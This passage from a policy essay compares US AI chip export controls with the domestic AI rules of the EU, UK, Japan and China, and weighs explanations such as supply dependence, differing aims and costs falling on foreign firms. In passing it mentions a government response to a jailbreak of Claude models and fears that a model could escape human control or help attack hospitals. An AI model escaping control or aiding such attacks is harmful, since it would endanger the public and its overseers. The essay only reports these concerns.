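Dependence on American chips could instead make allies copy American rules to keep their supply. Europe is a good test case because it has about 4% of the world's AI computing power, by Calcara and Meyers' figures, and the large "AI gigafactories" that the Commission supports will probably need American-designed chips.

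European governments saw the danger in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted some member states but would have capped advanced chip imports by others, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. According to Brussels Signal, the Commission objected the same day. It had reason to worry about the single market as well as the supply of chips, since companies can normally sell chips freely between member states.

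The Trump administration dropped the rule but sought a commitment in return for access to chips. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place".

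A $40 billion purchase of Nvidia chips would matter far more to Europe's computing capacity than to Nvidia's sales. A server with eight H200s sold for roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025. At that price, $40 billion would buy about 1.07 million chips, which is more than ten times the deployment planned for the UK but less than 5% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

The EU may not buy that many chips. The German Marshall Fund notes that the framework is not legally binding. A year after the leaders agreed the deal, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026), in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, found that both sides were struggling to keep many of its promises. The security condition may outlast the purchase commitment. The South China Morning Post read the condition as a sign that the United States still expected to control where the chips ended up.

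Although the Commission adopted its chip control only 18 days after the joint statement, the purchase agreement can't have caused the control. The member states had accepted the underlying commitment in May, two months before the leaders struck their deal. Earlier American pressure may have contributed.

The reach of US export controls also led the Netherlands to adopt more controls of its own, rather than simply rely on American ones. The Dutch government extended its control list in 2024 partly to take back licensing decisions that the United States had claimed.

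According to Calcara and Meyers, European leaders also fear that the United States will tighten or relax its controls in a deal with China in which they have no say. A government with its own controls can still refuse a sale after such a deal. Calcara and Meyers expect "managed interdependence", in which the two sides bargain over one issue at a time and the United States has more leverage.

European governments seem readier to accept American influence over chip exports than over their own technology rules. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026, according to an American official cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, 2026). French critics called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe", but its declaration is not legally binding. In November EU governments objected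 when the United States tried to turn it into a wider economic security pact, partly out of concern for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

### Do the rules serve different aims?

A government may want to deny computing power to a rival's army while worrying about different things at home, such as safety, rights or political control. It would then have no reason to make its domestic and outward rules equally strict. The scope of the rules supports this explanation. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, and China's filing requirement for chatbots exempts models that the public can't use, while American chip controls depend heavily on the buyer and the destination.

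Calcara and Meyers distinguish three aims of American export controls: denying technology to adversaries, protecting an industrial lead, and gaining leverage in trade talks. In 2025 the United States reportedly allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The fee doesn't make the chip less useful to an army, so military rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

American officials have also used security law for domestic safety. President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to obtain developers' test results, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic used export law to deal with a jailbreak. So the two purposes are less separate in practice than the explanation requires.

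If officials fear the Chinese armed forces, they can reasonably withhold chips from China and leave American developers alone. Strict controls abroad and weak duties at home are harder to defend if officials fear that a model could escape human control or help amateurs attack a hospital's computers, because the developer's nationality makes little difference to those dangers.

The US government could reply that it can stop an American company quickly but lacks that power over a Chinese one. The withdrawal of the two Claude models supports that reply, but it also shows the weakness of relying on improvised powers, because the government acted only after the models were on sale and never published its reasons.

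The claim that rules differ because their aims differ is also hard to disprove, since one can always attribute two unequal rules to two separate purposes. Changes over time are a better test. If military rivalry alone drove the chip controls, the United States should have relaxed them only when that rivalry eased. Instead, it allowed H20 and H200 sales during trade negotiations, with no comparable change in the military relationship.

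### Do outsiders pay most of the cost?

Most of the developers that face the AI Act's strictest duties are American, and France's Mistral is the best-known European exception. American chip controls deprive foreign buyers of chips. Each government might therefore be strict where most of the burden falls on foreign companies.

The EU's behaviour fits this explanation quite well. In November 2023, when Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the underlying models. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which affect many European companies, but kept the duties for models on schedule. However, the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which gave the Commission another reason for the delay.

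The US government has long complained that European technology rules burden American companies. The European Parliament approved the Turnberry trade deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, reports that it remained unclear whether the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms would survive American pressure. Those laws are separate from the AI Act, so the dispute is better evidence of how American officials view EU regulation than of the Act's costs.

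Europeans make a similar complaint about American export controls. According to Calcara and Meyers, some policymakers suspected that the controls favoured American toolmakers, several of which regularly received licences for China while the Dutch government restricted ASML. American officials could answer that the share of ASML's revenue coming from China kept rising. The November 2026 rule on data centres partly supports the European suspicion, because it exempts American cloud companies that file reports.

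American companies still bear a large part of the cost. Nvidia lost sales in China, and it attacked the Diffusion Rule as a threat to American competitiveness. California's AI law also falls mainly on companies with headquarters in the state.

The UK and Japan fit the explanation badly. Most leading models used there come from foreign companies, so binding duties would fall largely on those companies, yet neither government has imposed them. The governments may fear losing investment or early access to models, in which case dependence on foreign companies discourages regulation.

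China's filing system is the hardest case, because it mainly burdens Chinese companies, while the leading American chatbots are not officially available on the mainland. The government could exclude foreign rivals without putting its own developers through the process, which weakens the argument that the filing protects Chinese companies by keeping those rivals out.

Local governments offset some of the cost by rewarding companies that file, but they do so to attract AI companies, so the rewards are weak evidence of the national regulator's intentions. Political control explains the filing requirement much better, since the regulator accepts a cost to Chinese developers to supervise what the public reads. The government makes a similar choice when it keeps H200s off the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, even though Chinese AI companies then pay more for computing power.

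### Where do the explanations overlap?

Eight governments are too few to test five explanations, especially since they did not decide independently. For example, the chip lists of the UK, Japan, South Korea and the EU may all be adaptations of one American decision.

In several cases, two or more explanations predict the same policy. Future decisions could help to separate them.

| Policy | Explanations that fit | Evidence that would help |
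|---|---|---|
| The United States licenses chips but has no federal AI statute for developers | Supply position, legal powers, different aims | How strictly the Commerce Department used new powers over models if Congress granted them |
| The EU binds developers, most of them American | Legal powers, different aims, cost to outsiders | Whether the Commission treated Mistral as strictly as OpenAI for the same breach |
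| Allies license AI chips | Legal powers, different aims, dependence on American chips | Whether allies refused sales to China that the United States had approved |
| The Netherlands licenses lithography machines | Supply position, different aims, American pressure | Whether the Dutch government kept its controls if the United States relaxed its own |

Evidence on the allied chip lists may take time to appear. The easier American review does not cover H200s resold from Europe, so European authorities have had few chances to refuse a sale that the United States would allow.
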